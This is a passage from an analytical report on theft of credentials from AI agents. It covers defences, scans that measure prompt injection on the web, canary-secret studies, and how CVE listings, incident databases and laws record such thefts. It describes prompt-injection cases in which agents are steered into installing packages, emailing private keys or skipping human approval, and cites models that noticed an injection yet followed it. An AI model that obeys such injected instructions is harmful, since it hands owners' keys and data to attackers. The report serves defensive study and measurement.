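Narrower permissions limit the damage regardless of speed. Khan advised Cline to publish its nightly versions under a separate name, with a credential that works only for that name. An attacker with the stolen token could then have reached only people who had chosen to test unfinished versions, not everyone who installed Cline. Narrower read access would also have protected the private file in GitLost.

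METR's key was already narrow by the usual standard, because it gave access only to models that anyone can pay to use. But it had no limit on the amount of use, which was what the thief wanted. A daily usage limit is also a way to restrict a key's permissions, and it may be the most useful one for model keys.

### Blocking the way out, or asking a person

Limits on outgoing traffic work best when the secret has to go to an address the software doesn't normally contact. A short list of permitted addresses would have stopped Claude Code from sending its key to an attacker's server, and would have made Amazon Q's inherited credentials much harder to send out. It might also have stopped the Cline theft. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* traces an outside data-collection address to the account that opened issue 8904, and a release job has no reason to contact that address.

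The same list would not have protected Guan's three agents, which leaked their keys through GitHub itself. It would not have helped METR either, because the attacker was already connected to the control page and received the agent's answer over that connection.

Human approval can stop an attack that filters miss. If the owner of Kukuy's agent had been shown the outgoing email with a private key in it, they would have had good reason to refuse. But the request for approval often comes too late. Claude Code asked users whether they trusted a project only after it had sent the API key. Anthropic patched this before Check Point disclosed it in February 2026. Amazon Q started the attacker's program without asking, and Amazon fixed this by adding the question.

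Someone who has just downloaded a project to use it will probably give approval when asked. Asking for approval also doesn't protect a credential that works without it, as Cline's publishing token did.

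## How often it happens, according to scans, planted secrets and counts

Nobody knows how often outsiders steal credentials from AI agents. Calculating a rate would require the number of thefts in a period and the number of agents in use, and both are unknown. Some victims never notice a theft, and others don't report it. Nobody keeps a register of agents, since anyone can install a framework such as OpenClaw at home, and one person may run many agents. Even with an exact count of agents, the rate would be crude, because an agent that answers strangers' email is at far greater risk than one that edits files on a disconnected computer.

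Researchers have instead counted things that are easier to observe: instructions for AI systems in web pages, planted secrets that somebody later used, and keys that developers published by accident.

### Hidden instructions on web pages

Common Crawl is a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages in each monthly snapshot. For *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Brunner, Liu and Pande of Google searched several snapshots for prompt injections. They first looked for common phrases, such as those telling a model to ignore its instructions. They then used Google's Gemini model to assess whether each passage fitted the page around it, and people checked the results. Most of the phrase matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection, so a phrase search alone would have been misleading.

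Many of the remaining injections were not attacks. Some were pranks, some asked for a particular kind of summary, and others tried to keep AI crawlers away or get assistants to recommend a business. A small number were meant to steal data. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* reports that some of these asked for credentials and gave an email address to send them to. Google found few advanced attacks and concluded that attackers were not yet widely using the methods researchers had published in 2025.

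The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, a pace that would triple it in a year. Google published only the percentage, so the number of cases may still be small. The category also includes attempts to delete files, so the increase doesn't show whether attempts to steal credentials became more common.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion pages, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases and checked the matches by hand, many of them in groups. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. They found another 3,312 through Censys and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected computers, for a total of 15,387.

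| Apparent purpose | Injections | Share of all 15,387 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 57.8% |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 26.6% |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | 20.1% |
| Replacing the model's task, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 17.1% |
| Promoting a product, website or job candidate | 1,521 | 9.9% |
| Extracting data | 13 | 0.08% |

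The shares add up to more than 100% because one injection can have several purposes. Of the 13 injections meant to extract data, nine targeted the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Only four targeted secrets, about one in every 3,850 injections overall. Even if all four came from Common Crawl, that would be one page in 300 million.

These figures are minimums. The search could find only wording on its list, and a website can show an injection to AI agents while giving Common Crawl's crawler a clean page. Neither study covered private email or pages behind a login. "Dan" made his request by email, in ordinary office language. A search for blunt commands to ignore instructions would probably also have missed the issue title that started the Cline theft, which was written as an instruction for Claude to install a package.

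Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, uses the company's data on web threats. Its researchers found injections meant to delete databases, buy subscriptions and obtain a company's contact list. One scam advertisement for "military glasses" contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. None of these examples aimed to steal credentials. They support Unit 42's conclusion that attackers were actively using the technique, and they include more serious aims than most of the injected text found in Common Crawl. But Khodayari and colleagues point out that neither Unit 42 nor Google estimated how common injections are.

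Unit 42's article opens with a notice telling AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes. A scan for text addressed to AI systems could easily pick up that notice, which is one reason counts of such text are a poor measure of the number of attacks.

### Evidence that the attempts work

Unit 42 rated each injection by what the attacker wanted, because it had little information about which ones succeeded. It knew of no confirmed case of an injection like the one in the scam advertisement fooling a working ad-review system.

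Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections they had found, each on a different web page. They prepared each page in four formats and asked 13 models to summarize it. The models followed the injection in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or about 1.6%. Small models did so 8% of the time when they received plain text, which lacks the formatting that shows a passage was hidden. Commercial models whose weights are not public did so in 0.6% of runs across all formats. In six runs, the model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

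This is evidence that ordinary injections on the web can change a model's output. It is much weaker evidence about theft, because the models were writing summaries and had no keys to reveal or tools to send them with. Only four of the 15,387 injections were requests for secrets, so the sample of 100 probably included few or none of them.

Wiz came closer to observing successful attacks by running decoy servers for 90 days with AI software on them, including the agent frameworks LangChain and Flowise. Attackers tried to make agents run a command that contacted an address the attackers controlled, which would show them that the command had run. When this worked, they installed cryptocurrency-mining software.

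Wiz attributes these attacks to prompt injection, but it inferred the prompts from commands that ran on the servers rather than capturing them. An ordinary software flaw could leave similar traces. If Wiz is right, the attackers probably sent the prompts directly to the agents, as the METR attacker did, instead of hiding them in a document. They also wanted computing power. The attackers who looked for keys did so on decoys running LiteLLM, using ordinary code to search the program's memory for its master key.

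The web scans may already be out of date, since the newest snapshot is from February 2026. Underhill (2026) reported on August 13, in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents. Ready-made tools would let people with little skill use methods that Google had found mostly in research papers. The report does not establish that anyone has stolen a credential with these tools. A new scan might show whether attacks have become more common, although a good tool would avoid the phrases that scans look for.

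### Two million planted secrets

Planted secrets can reveal successful thefts as well as attempts, because trying to use one sets off an alarm. The Dragos study of two million prompts relied on them. HD Moore, the company's chief research officer, published it on November 19 (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*).

Many customers reach AI models through a router, a company such as OpenRouter that passes each prompt to one of the many providers running the models. Moore put different secrets in each prompt, such as a key to an empty AWS account, a password or a private web address, and sent each prompt only once, to one provider. If somebody later used a secret, Moore could tell which prompt had been read.

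KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that Moore also used the prompts to map the routes they took. Each prompt contained a link to an image on a Dragos server, and any system that fetched the image revealed its address. Moore traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system he could not identify.

He found three kinds of leak:

- **Break-ins at providers.** Attackers were stealing data from three providers, in one case since mid-July. The largest theft involved about 200 AWS keys, sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. The attacker took every request Moore sent in those periods, including some that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Moore therefore thinks the attacker was copying requests as they arrived.
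- **Resellers reading prompts.** Some sellers on an open marketplace offered models at the lowest price, switched on logging and collected their customers' prompts. A person on a home internet connection in France took passwords from two prompts and typed them in by hand to try to log in to a server.
- **Ignored privacy settings.** A Chinese AI lab, which Moore does not name, opened the private links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models between July and October. These included about two-thirds of the prompts marked to prevent data collection or storage.

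The evidence of theft is strongest for the break-ins, because the attackers used the keys. They tested some within hours, searched the AWS accounts for data and tried to create new users to keep their access. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one key Moore planted on October 21 was in use the next day and three weeks later. The Chinese lab's systems opened links, which is evidence that the lab processed text it had been asked not to keep, but not that it stole credentials. People also opened one link, which appeared in a workplace chat 24 days after Moore sent it and was opened in Beijing and Shanghai within two minutes.

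*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenRouter removed three providers after the study. OpenRouter also stopped listing 125 model services as meeting its standard for not storing prompts. By December 1 it had not named the removed providers, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). OpenRouter says the findings showed no breach of its own systems. Neither company has said whether the three removed providers are the three that Moore found compromised.

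### What Moore's results mean for agents

Moore put the secrets into the prompts himself, so no agent had to be tricked into revealing them. His study shows that a credential can be stolen after it reaches the context, even if the agent behaves perfectly. In the earlier backup example, a thief at the provider could take the password from the log, and the owner would find nothing wrong on their own computer. The study can't measure how often agents put credentials into their context, or how often injected text makes them reveal one.

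The results don't provide a theft rate for prompts either. About 200 keys from two million prompts would be one in 10,000, but the risk was not spread evenly. The largest theft would have taken everything customers sent through one provider at the time, and nothing from customers of secure providers. Moore's prompts also weren't representative of what customers send or which providers they use. A planted secret reveals a theft only if the thief tries to use it.

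In hrbrmstr's smaller test, six machines rented from Google's cloud took 53 fake AWS credentials from decoy web servers over six days. The machines downloaded files that the servers had left open, so the test measured searches for exposed files, not attacks on agents.

Moore's method could be adapted to measure theft from agents. GitGuardian, which sells planted secrets, recommends putting them beside real credentials in the configuration files that agents and attackers are likely to search. If 3,000 owners did this for a year and none received an alarm, the yearly rate of theft from agents like theirs would probably be below 0.1%, by the 3/*n* rule used earlier for the OpenClaw challenge. That rate would include only thefts in which the thief tried the planted secret. Owners who received an alarm also wouldn't know from it whether the thief had manipulated the agent or used ordinary malware.

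### Keys that developers published themselves

The largest figures come from counts of public code. GitGuardian found 28.6 million new secrets on public GitHub in 2025, up 34% from the year before. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counts 1,275,105 secrets for AI services, up 81%, which implies about 704,000 in 2024. The AI total includes 113,000 keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese model company.

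These are exposures, which typically happen when a developer publishes a program with a key left in it, without an agent giving the key away or a thief breaking in. The count excludes credentials in private places, such as the METR researcher's server and the secret store of Cline's release job. The number of published keys could therefore rise while thefts from agents fell.

The increase in leaked keys isn't clear evidence that developers have become more careless. If twice as many developers use AI services and each is as careful as before, about twice as many keys will end up in public code.

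GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2% of code changes made with Claude Code's help, compared with 1.5% of all public changes. It warns against blaming the tool for the difference, since developers still decide what to publish. People who use Claude Code may also be more likely to work on programs that need keys.

GitGuardian also analyzed 6,943 machines infected in Shai-Hulud 2, an attack that spread through software packages. It found 33,185 different secrets on them, almost five per machine, and 59% of the machines ran automated build and release jobs. The attackers didn't need to manipulate an AI agent, so the count doesn't measure how often secrets are stolen through agents. It helps estimate how many secrets a thief could take through an agent on such a machine.

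### How thefts disappear from the record

Public cases are the remaining source, and they are only a fraction of the total. For a theft to appear correctly in a public record, somebody has to detect it, somebody has to disclose it, and whoever records it has to recognize what happened. As a formula:

recorded cases = thefts × share detected × share disclosed × share correctly classified

Each share is a share of the cases left after the previous step. For example, the share disclosed is the share of detected thefts that become public. A case counts as correctly classified if it is recorded as the theft of a credential from an agent.

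Suppose there were 1,000 thefts in a year. If victims detected 20% of them, 200 would remain. If 10% of those became public, there would be 20 public cases, and if half of the public accounts identified the agent's part, the record would contain 10. These shares are invented, as are all the numbers in the following table:

| Thefts | Share detected | Share disclosed | Share correctly classified | Recorded cases |
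| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 50% | 80% | 50% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 10% | 50% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 5% | 20% | 10 |

Ten recorded cases could mean 50 thefts or 10,000, depending on the share disclosed. A change in recorded cases may also not reflect a change in thefts. If a new law raised the share disclosed from 10% to 30%, recorded cases would triple even if thefts stayed the same.

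An empty record is also weak evidence that no thefts occurred. In the middle row of the table, each theft has a 1% chance of being recorded. If thefts are independent, the chance that 100 of them leave no record is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With about 300 thefts, the chance falls to 5%. A flaw such as Guan's, which has no known criminal use, could therefore still have been used in a fair number of thefts.

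Nobody has measured what share of thefts are detected, but the known cases suggest that detection is poor. METR took three weeks to notice the use of its key, and all three providers in Moore's study learned of their break-ins from him. Averages from such cases would still be too optimistic, because they leave out thefts that nobody detects.

The share of thefts disclosed depends partly on who is legally required to report them. Thefts that companies do disclose can still be misclassified. For example, someone counting from Cline's security advisory alone would miss the injected issue title.

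Some thefts are also more likely to be noticed than others. Somebody will probably notice $600,000 of usage or an altered program on a public registry. A thief who copies a mailbox token and quietly reads the mail is much less likely to be caught. The public record therefore probably overrepresents expensive or conspicuous thefts.

Some errors raise the count instead, such as Kapoor's doubled total for Composio and The Decoder's treatment of Moltbook as prompt injection. The formula leaves out such false entries, so they have to be added to the recorded cases. They matter most when the record is short. If it held 10 genuine cases and 5 mistaken ones, a third of it would be wrong.

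## Who records these thefts and who must report them

The public record of thefts from AI agents depends partly on where people can report them. Existing catalogues cover software flaws, harm involving AI, or methods of attack. Nobody set one up to count stolen agent credentials, so a case can appear in four of them or in none. Laws on reporting security incidents fill little of this gap, because most apply only if a theft exposes personal data, disrupts an important service or causes a large financial loss.

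### Why a stolen key rarely gets a CVE

A CVE gives a flaw a number and lists the affected products, but it doesn't record who lost something because of the flaw. Each flaw gets one CVE, whether thieves used it a thousand times or only its discoverer ever used it.

Organizations called numbering authorities assign CVE numbers, and many are software makers that cover their own products. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, the maker usually gets the first chance to decide whether a flaw receives a number. If the flaw is already public and the maker refuses or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide instead. Anthropic became the authority for its own software on July 28, 2026, as Callahan reports in *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*. A researcher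 who publishes a flaw in Claude Code, as Guan did in April, can now ask Anthropic for a CVE number and appeal if it doesn't answer within 72 hours.

Several of the rules bear on how agents lose credentials:

- **Insecure default settings** should normally count as flaws. This favors a CVE for attacks like Meged's, which worked on the vendors' default configurations.
- **Changes an owner makes to the defaults** should not count if people commonly understand them. GitLost probably falls here, since it depended on an owner giving the agent access to private projects.
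- **Software that was never publicly available** should not get a CVE. That would exclude the METR researcher's control page.
- **Getting past a defense that is imperfect by nature** should not usually count either. A vendor could argue that a model's training to resist injected instructions is such a defense.

Prompt injection is therefore hard to classify. The minutes of the CVE Board (2025) record that a working group had drafted a guide to when AI flaws, including prompt injection, should get a CVE. The group thought that most problems arise in the applications built around models, not in the models. A flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools fits that view. According to GCVE, a crafted prompt could make one of the tools skip the step where a person approves code before it runs. Amazon could repair that step without making any model more resistant to prompt injection, and the flaw got a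 CVE in August 2026.

A warning in the documentation can also decide whether a flaw keeps its CVE. According to Vulners, a vulnerability search service, a numbering authority withdrew CVE-2026-35022, which concerned Claude Code. The authority considered the behavior intended because Claude Code's help text tells users to run its unattended mode only in folders they trust. A related entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-35021 Detail*, is marked "Disputed". Google gave its highest severity rating to a similar weakness in how Gemini CLI handled untrusted folders. The details may justify different treatment, but a count of CVEs would include the Gemini CLI flaw and leave out the withdrawn Claude Code one.

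Finding the AI cases among existing CVEs is a separate problem. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) describes a system of AI agents built to sort entries from 2021 to 2025 into those unrelated to AI, about the AI supply chain, or about attacks on AI itself. MITRE's separate list of software weaknesses has had a category for prompt injection since 2024, but the category helps only if whoever writes the CVE uses it.

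### One altered release in four databases

Cline's altered release has at least four database entries. They describe the same event in different ways:

- **Cline's advisory**, which OSV reproduces, has no CVE number and no weakness type. It tells users how to update Cline and remove OpenClaw.
- **OSV's *MAL-2026-1380*** lists the release as a malicious package, while repeating Cline's statement that OpenClaw itself is not malicious.
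- **Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting cline package, versions =2.3.0* (2026)** confirms that no CVE is available. It credits Khan, who found the flaw in Cline's workflow but not the altered release, and dates the event to February 16, a day too early.
- **Entry 1680 of the AI Incident Database** describes the prompt injection and the poisoned cache, with the word "reportedly".

Anyone adding up entries across databases could count this theft four times. Current CVE rules would allow, but don't require, a CVE for a product that someone has tampered with. The vulnerable workflow is a worse fit for a CVE, because it ran only in Cline's own repository and users had nothing to patch.

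### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database collects published reports of harm involving AI and groups them by event. Anyone can submit a report, and editors prepare the entries. The Cline entry names one editor, Daniel Atherton.

The entry links to five reports, including Khan's article and Cline's advisory and post-mortem. It doesn't link to Bargury's reconstruction, so a reader would not learn about issue 8904 or the account that opened it. The entry dates the incident to February 17, when someone published the altered release. The thief probably took the token two or three weeks earlier, so a chart of thefts by month based on this database could put the case in the wrong month.

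The database can apply several classification schemes, but the Cline entry shows no classification and has no field for a stolen credential. The database's software suggests similar incidents by comparing their wording. For the Cline theft, it suggests a copyright dispute over GitHub Copilot, biased pictures from an image generator, and climate misinformation on YouTube, none of which would help someone looking for other stolen agent keys.

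An incident normally can't enter the database until a report of it has been published elsewhere. Readers can check that report, but they can't use the database to discover a theft the victim has kept quiet. The theft of METR's key could not have qualified before METR published its account on August 31, unless someone else had written about it first.

### A demonstration that the OECD's monitor counted as harm

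The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news articles about AI. AI software summarises each event and explains whether it is an "incident", where harm occurred, or a "hazard", where harm could have occurred. According to the site, the results are not the OECD's official views.

In April 2026 the monitor recorded a finding by the company Capsule Security that text entered in public forms could make Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce leak company data. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* classifies this as an incident. Its machine-written explanation describes the flaws as "exploited in practice (not just theoretical)" and refers to "realized harm". But the summary on the same page credits the discovery to a security company and mentions no criminal or victim, so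 on that evidence the case was a demonstration.

The software probably classified the attack as harmful because it worked. Capsule's researchers did get data out, just as Guan got keys out of three coding agents, but a leak that researchers cause in a test does not harm a customer. Security companies publish demonstrations far more often than victims disclose thefts, so if the software often makes this mistake, the monitor's incident count will mostly reflect how much security researchers publish.

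The monitor also lists a real theft, in which malware copied a victim's OpenClaw files. OECD's *Infostealer Malware Compromises OpenClaw AI Assistant Data* correctly calls it an incident, but files the harm under "Human or fundamental rights", while the Capsule case is under "Economic/Property". Neither entry has a field for what was taken or how the attacker got in, so a search by type of harm would separate two cases about data leaving an agent and mix each with unrelated events.

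### MITRE's public case studies and private exchange

MITRE's ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has categories for stolen agent credentials. *Credentials from AI Agent Configuration* covers attackers who read keys in an agent's settings, which fits the case of the infected OpenClaw machine. *AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting* covers attackers who use an agent to search connected services, such as a mailbox or a code host, for credentials, as "Dan" did in the Varonis tests. The METR theft could fit the first category, but METR does not explain where the agent found the key. The theft of Cline's token fits neither category well because the attacker took it from a job that did not use an agent.

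ATLAS describes methods and illustrates them with selected cases, so it isn't a count of thefts either. Its four OpenClaw case studies (CS0048 to CS0051) all come from researchers' work, including O'Reilly's discovery of the open control pages.

PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes ATLAS data, labels the open control pages an "exercise" in *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution*. That label is misleading because, unlike in a test on the researcher's own machine, hundreds of the pages belonged to real people, and a thief could have read their keys before the researcher found them.

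In its February 9, 2026 review of the four cases, MITRE rated both credential techniques "demonstrated" rather than "realized", its rating for methods already used in real attacks. That was reasonable then, but the infected OpenClaw machine reported later that month would justify "realized" for credentials taken from an agent's settings.

MITRE also runs an exchange for incidents that victims do not want to publish. It launched the exchange in October 2024 after working with more than 15 companies (MITRE, 2024). Anyone can submit an incident through a public website, and MITRE then considers the sender's organization for membership in a trusted group that receives the anonymized reports. MITRE later announced plans to speed up this sharing (MITRE, 2025). A victim can use the exchange to warn other companies without admitting a theft to customers. But outsiders don't see the reports, so the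 exchange could receive many reports of stolen agent keys without changing any public count.

| Record | What it holds | Who submits | Who checks | What is public | Category for stolen agent credentials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE | Software flaws | Researchers and vendors | A numbering authority, often the vendor | The entry | No |
| Vendor advisory | Flaws or altered releases | The vendor | The vendor, sometimes also a code host | The advisory | No |
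| AI Incident Database | Published reports of harm | Anyone | Editors | The entry and its sources | No |
| OECD monitor | News about AI incidents and hazards | Software gathers articles | AI software writes the label | The entry | No |
| ATLAS case studies | Methods of attack, with examples | Researchers and MITRE | MITRE | The study | Yes, two techniques |
| MITRE's exchange | Incidents that victims report | Anyone | MITRE | Nothing beyond the trusted group | Not public |

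METR published its main account on its own website without using any of these. The post has no case number or standard labels, but it explains the cause of the theft better than any of the databases would have required. It also describes a flaw that apparently did no harm. In May, METR accidentally exposed a way to query its database through a public page, and a bug there could have revealed unpublished results, including some sensitive ones. An independent researcher reported the bug and received a bounty. Most of these records have no natural place for a near miss in one organization's private software, although other organizations could learn from it.

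### Why thefts and flaws go unrecorded

**Companies can fix hosted products without telling anyone.** When a vendor fixes software on its own servers, customers have nothing to install, and the vendor may see no reason to publish an advisory. For a time, only the provider of a hosted service could request a CVE for it. The CVE Program no longer allows an authority to refuse a CVE only because a product runs in the cloud or uses AI. It also recommends disclosing a flaw if people outside the company need to act.

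That recommendation should cover most flaws that could have leaked customers' keys, because customers still have to replace any key a thief may have copied.

**Bounty terms can delay publication.** Companies often pay a bounty only if the researcher agrees not to publish the flaw without permission. Under the CVE rules, a numbering authority that accepts requests only on terms that would obstruct a CVE loses its right to decide first whether to assign one, and the researcher can go to another authority. Researchers who want to be paid, or to stay on good terms with the company, may still prefer to wait.

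**Some projects reject reports of prompt injection.** OpenClaw had no bounty program, and a February 2026 copy of its security policy lists "Prompt injection attacks" and control pages left open to the internet as out of scope. Another version excludes reports of prompt injection only if the injection does not also get past one of the software's security controls.

The narrower exclusion is defensible, because OpenClaw's maintainers can't make every model resist every malicious email, and a small project could spend all its time reading versions of the same complaint. But owners can still lose keys to attacks that the maintainers can't fix. OpenClaw also asks anyone reporting an exposed secret to prove that it belongs to OpenClaw or opens OpenClaw's own systems, and warns that it may close other reports without action. An owner whose agent has emailed a private key to a stranger therefore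 can't file a report that the project will accept.

**Victims may be unable to find out what happened.** The agent's own records are the most likely place to learn that it gave a key away, but they can disappear quickly. Claude Code keeps transcripts for 30 days by default. METR took three weeks to notice a theft, and a victim that took slightly longer could lose the best evidence of the cause before noticing.

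A company that stores other people's credentials risks losing customers if it discloses a theft, and its account may help anyone who wants to sue. METR did publish, but only after about five months. Its post describes its security as of July 30, which suggests that much of the text was ready a month before it appeared.

Security companies have the opposite incentive, so the public record probably contains too many demonstrations relative to thefts.

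**The people who process reports are overloaded.** More than 700 people registered for a forum on AI and vulnerability discovery that the CVE Program (2026) held in July. Participants described duplicates, false positives and reports of flaws that an AI had invented. Daniel Larson of CISA described growing queues at the authorities that handle flaws no one else covers, and suppliers too busy to confirm reports on time. A report of a real flaw in a small agent tool could therefore wait a long time.

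### When holding back is reasonable

Publishing a flaw early can help attackers. Even before Khan published his article, his public tests seem to have given Cline's attacker an example to copy. Injected text is also easy to reuse, because someone who finds wording that works on one agent can try it on another product without writing code.

For ordinary software, researchers usually deal with this danger by giving the vendor time to release a fix. The CVE Program lets each authority's policy set the length of that delay. Delaying works less well for prompt injection, because no update will make a model immune and a vendor could wait indefinitely for a complete fix. The delay also protects nobody if the vendor fails to address the report, as Cline acknowledges it did with Khan's.

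A vendor can publish the affected versions, the credentials at risk and the steps users should take, while withholding the wording of the attack. Google's advisory on Gemini CLI gave users enough detail to review their own workflows. Some attackers will work out the wording themselves, but if the vendor says nothing, users are left with keys that may already have been stolen.

The argument for withholding details is much weaker once a theft is over and the victim has revoked the key. An attacker learns very little from a description of a broken login on a server that no longer exists. An active investigation or a second attack can still be a reason to wait. METR was dealing with hackers in May and might reasonably not have wanted to reveal its weaknesses then, but that alone would not explain why it waited until the end of August.

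### Which laws require a report

Suppose a thief gets a model API key from an agent and runs up a large bill, but takes no personal data. The table applies seven sets of rules to this case, according to their texts as enacted:

| Law | Who must report, and when | Deadline | Recipient | Would the stolen key trigger it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU data-protection law (GDPR) | Organizations responsible for personal data, after a breach of that data, unless risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after learning of it, where feasible | National data-protection authority | No |
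| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Mostly medium and large organizations in listed sectors, after a significant incident | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later | National response team or authority | Only if the loss or disruption is serious |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products sold in the EU, after attackers exploit a flaw in a product or a severe incident affects its security | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report later | National response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Only if the key endangers the product |
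| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems and of the most powerful general models, after a serious incident | Generally 15 days at most for high-risk systems, "without undue delay" for models | National authorities or the EU's AI Office | No |
| US securities rules | Listed companies, after an incident that matters to investors | Four business days after deciding that it does | Securities and Exchange Commission | Only if the loss matters to investors |
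| CIRCIA, a US law on critical infrastructure | Organizations that CISA's final rule covers, after a substantial incident | 72 hours after reasonably believing it happened | CISA | Possibly, where the final rule applies |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, after a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority if lives are in danger | No |

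In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR reporting deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for breaches that put people at high risk. CIRCIA requires no reports until CISA's final rule takes effect, and CISA had moved its target for that rule from October 2025 to May 2026.

Stealing a credential can lead to a personal data breach under the GDPR if the credential opens a mailbox or a customer database. Unauthorized access to personal data counts as a breach, so a thief who reads the mail has caused one even without copying anything. A token tied to a named person's account may also count as personal data. Composio's loss of 5,001 GitHub tokens is therefore much more likely to involve the GDPR than METR's loss of one model key.

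Under NIS2, the size of the bill can determine whether a theft must be reported. For cloud services and several other kinds of digital provider, an incident is significant under an EU regulation if it causes, or could cause, a direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. For a provider with a turnover of €8 million, the threshold is €400,000. The $600,000 of usage in the METR case would have exceeded that if a provider of this size had paid for it. But METR is an American nonprofit and was using free credits, so the theft caused it no comparable loss.

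The Cyber Resilience Act fits the Cline theft better than any other law in the table. Its reporting duties began on September 11, 2026, about seven months after the altered release. They cover incidents that could lead to malicious code in a product, so a stolen publishing token might have to be reported before anyone uses it. If the duties had applied in February, the anonymous email to Khan could have started Cline's 24-hour reporting deadline, provided Cline had investigated it and found that the token still worked. The law might not cover Cline's free program, because it exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

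The two AI laws are the least useful for getting these thefts reported. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. SB 53 covers events such as catastrophic harm, or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury. A key to a public model gives a thief paid access to the model but not the weights. SB 53 also puts the duty to report on the developer, so an evaluator like METR would not have to report anything under it.

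The US securities rules set no minimum loss for reporting. A $600,000 loss would rarely matter to investors in a large company, though it could at a very small one, and a theft that destroyed customers' trust might matter whatever the amount lost. The four days begin when the company decides that the incident is material, not when it discovers the theft, but it must decide without unreasonable delay.

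CISA's 2024 proposal for the CIRCIA rule would require a report when an intruder gets into a covered organization's systems through a compromised supplier. A hospital or power company whose keys were stolen through the poisoned LiteLLM releases might have to report the theft under such a rule, even if it suffered no disruption.

Most of these reports would not become public, even if companies filed every one on time. Securities disclosures are public, but reports under the other laws go mainly to authorities. The GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act can also require a company to warn the people affected, and some of those warnings become public. Under SB 53, California publishes only anonymized yearly summaries, starting in 2027.
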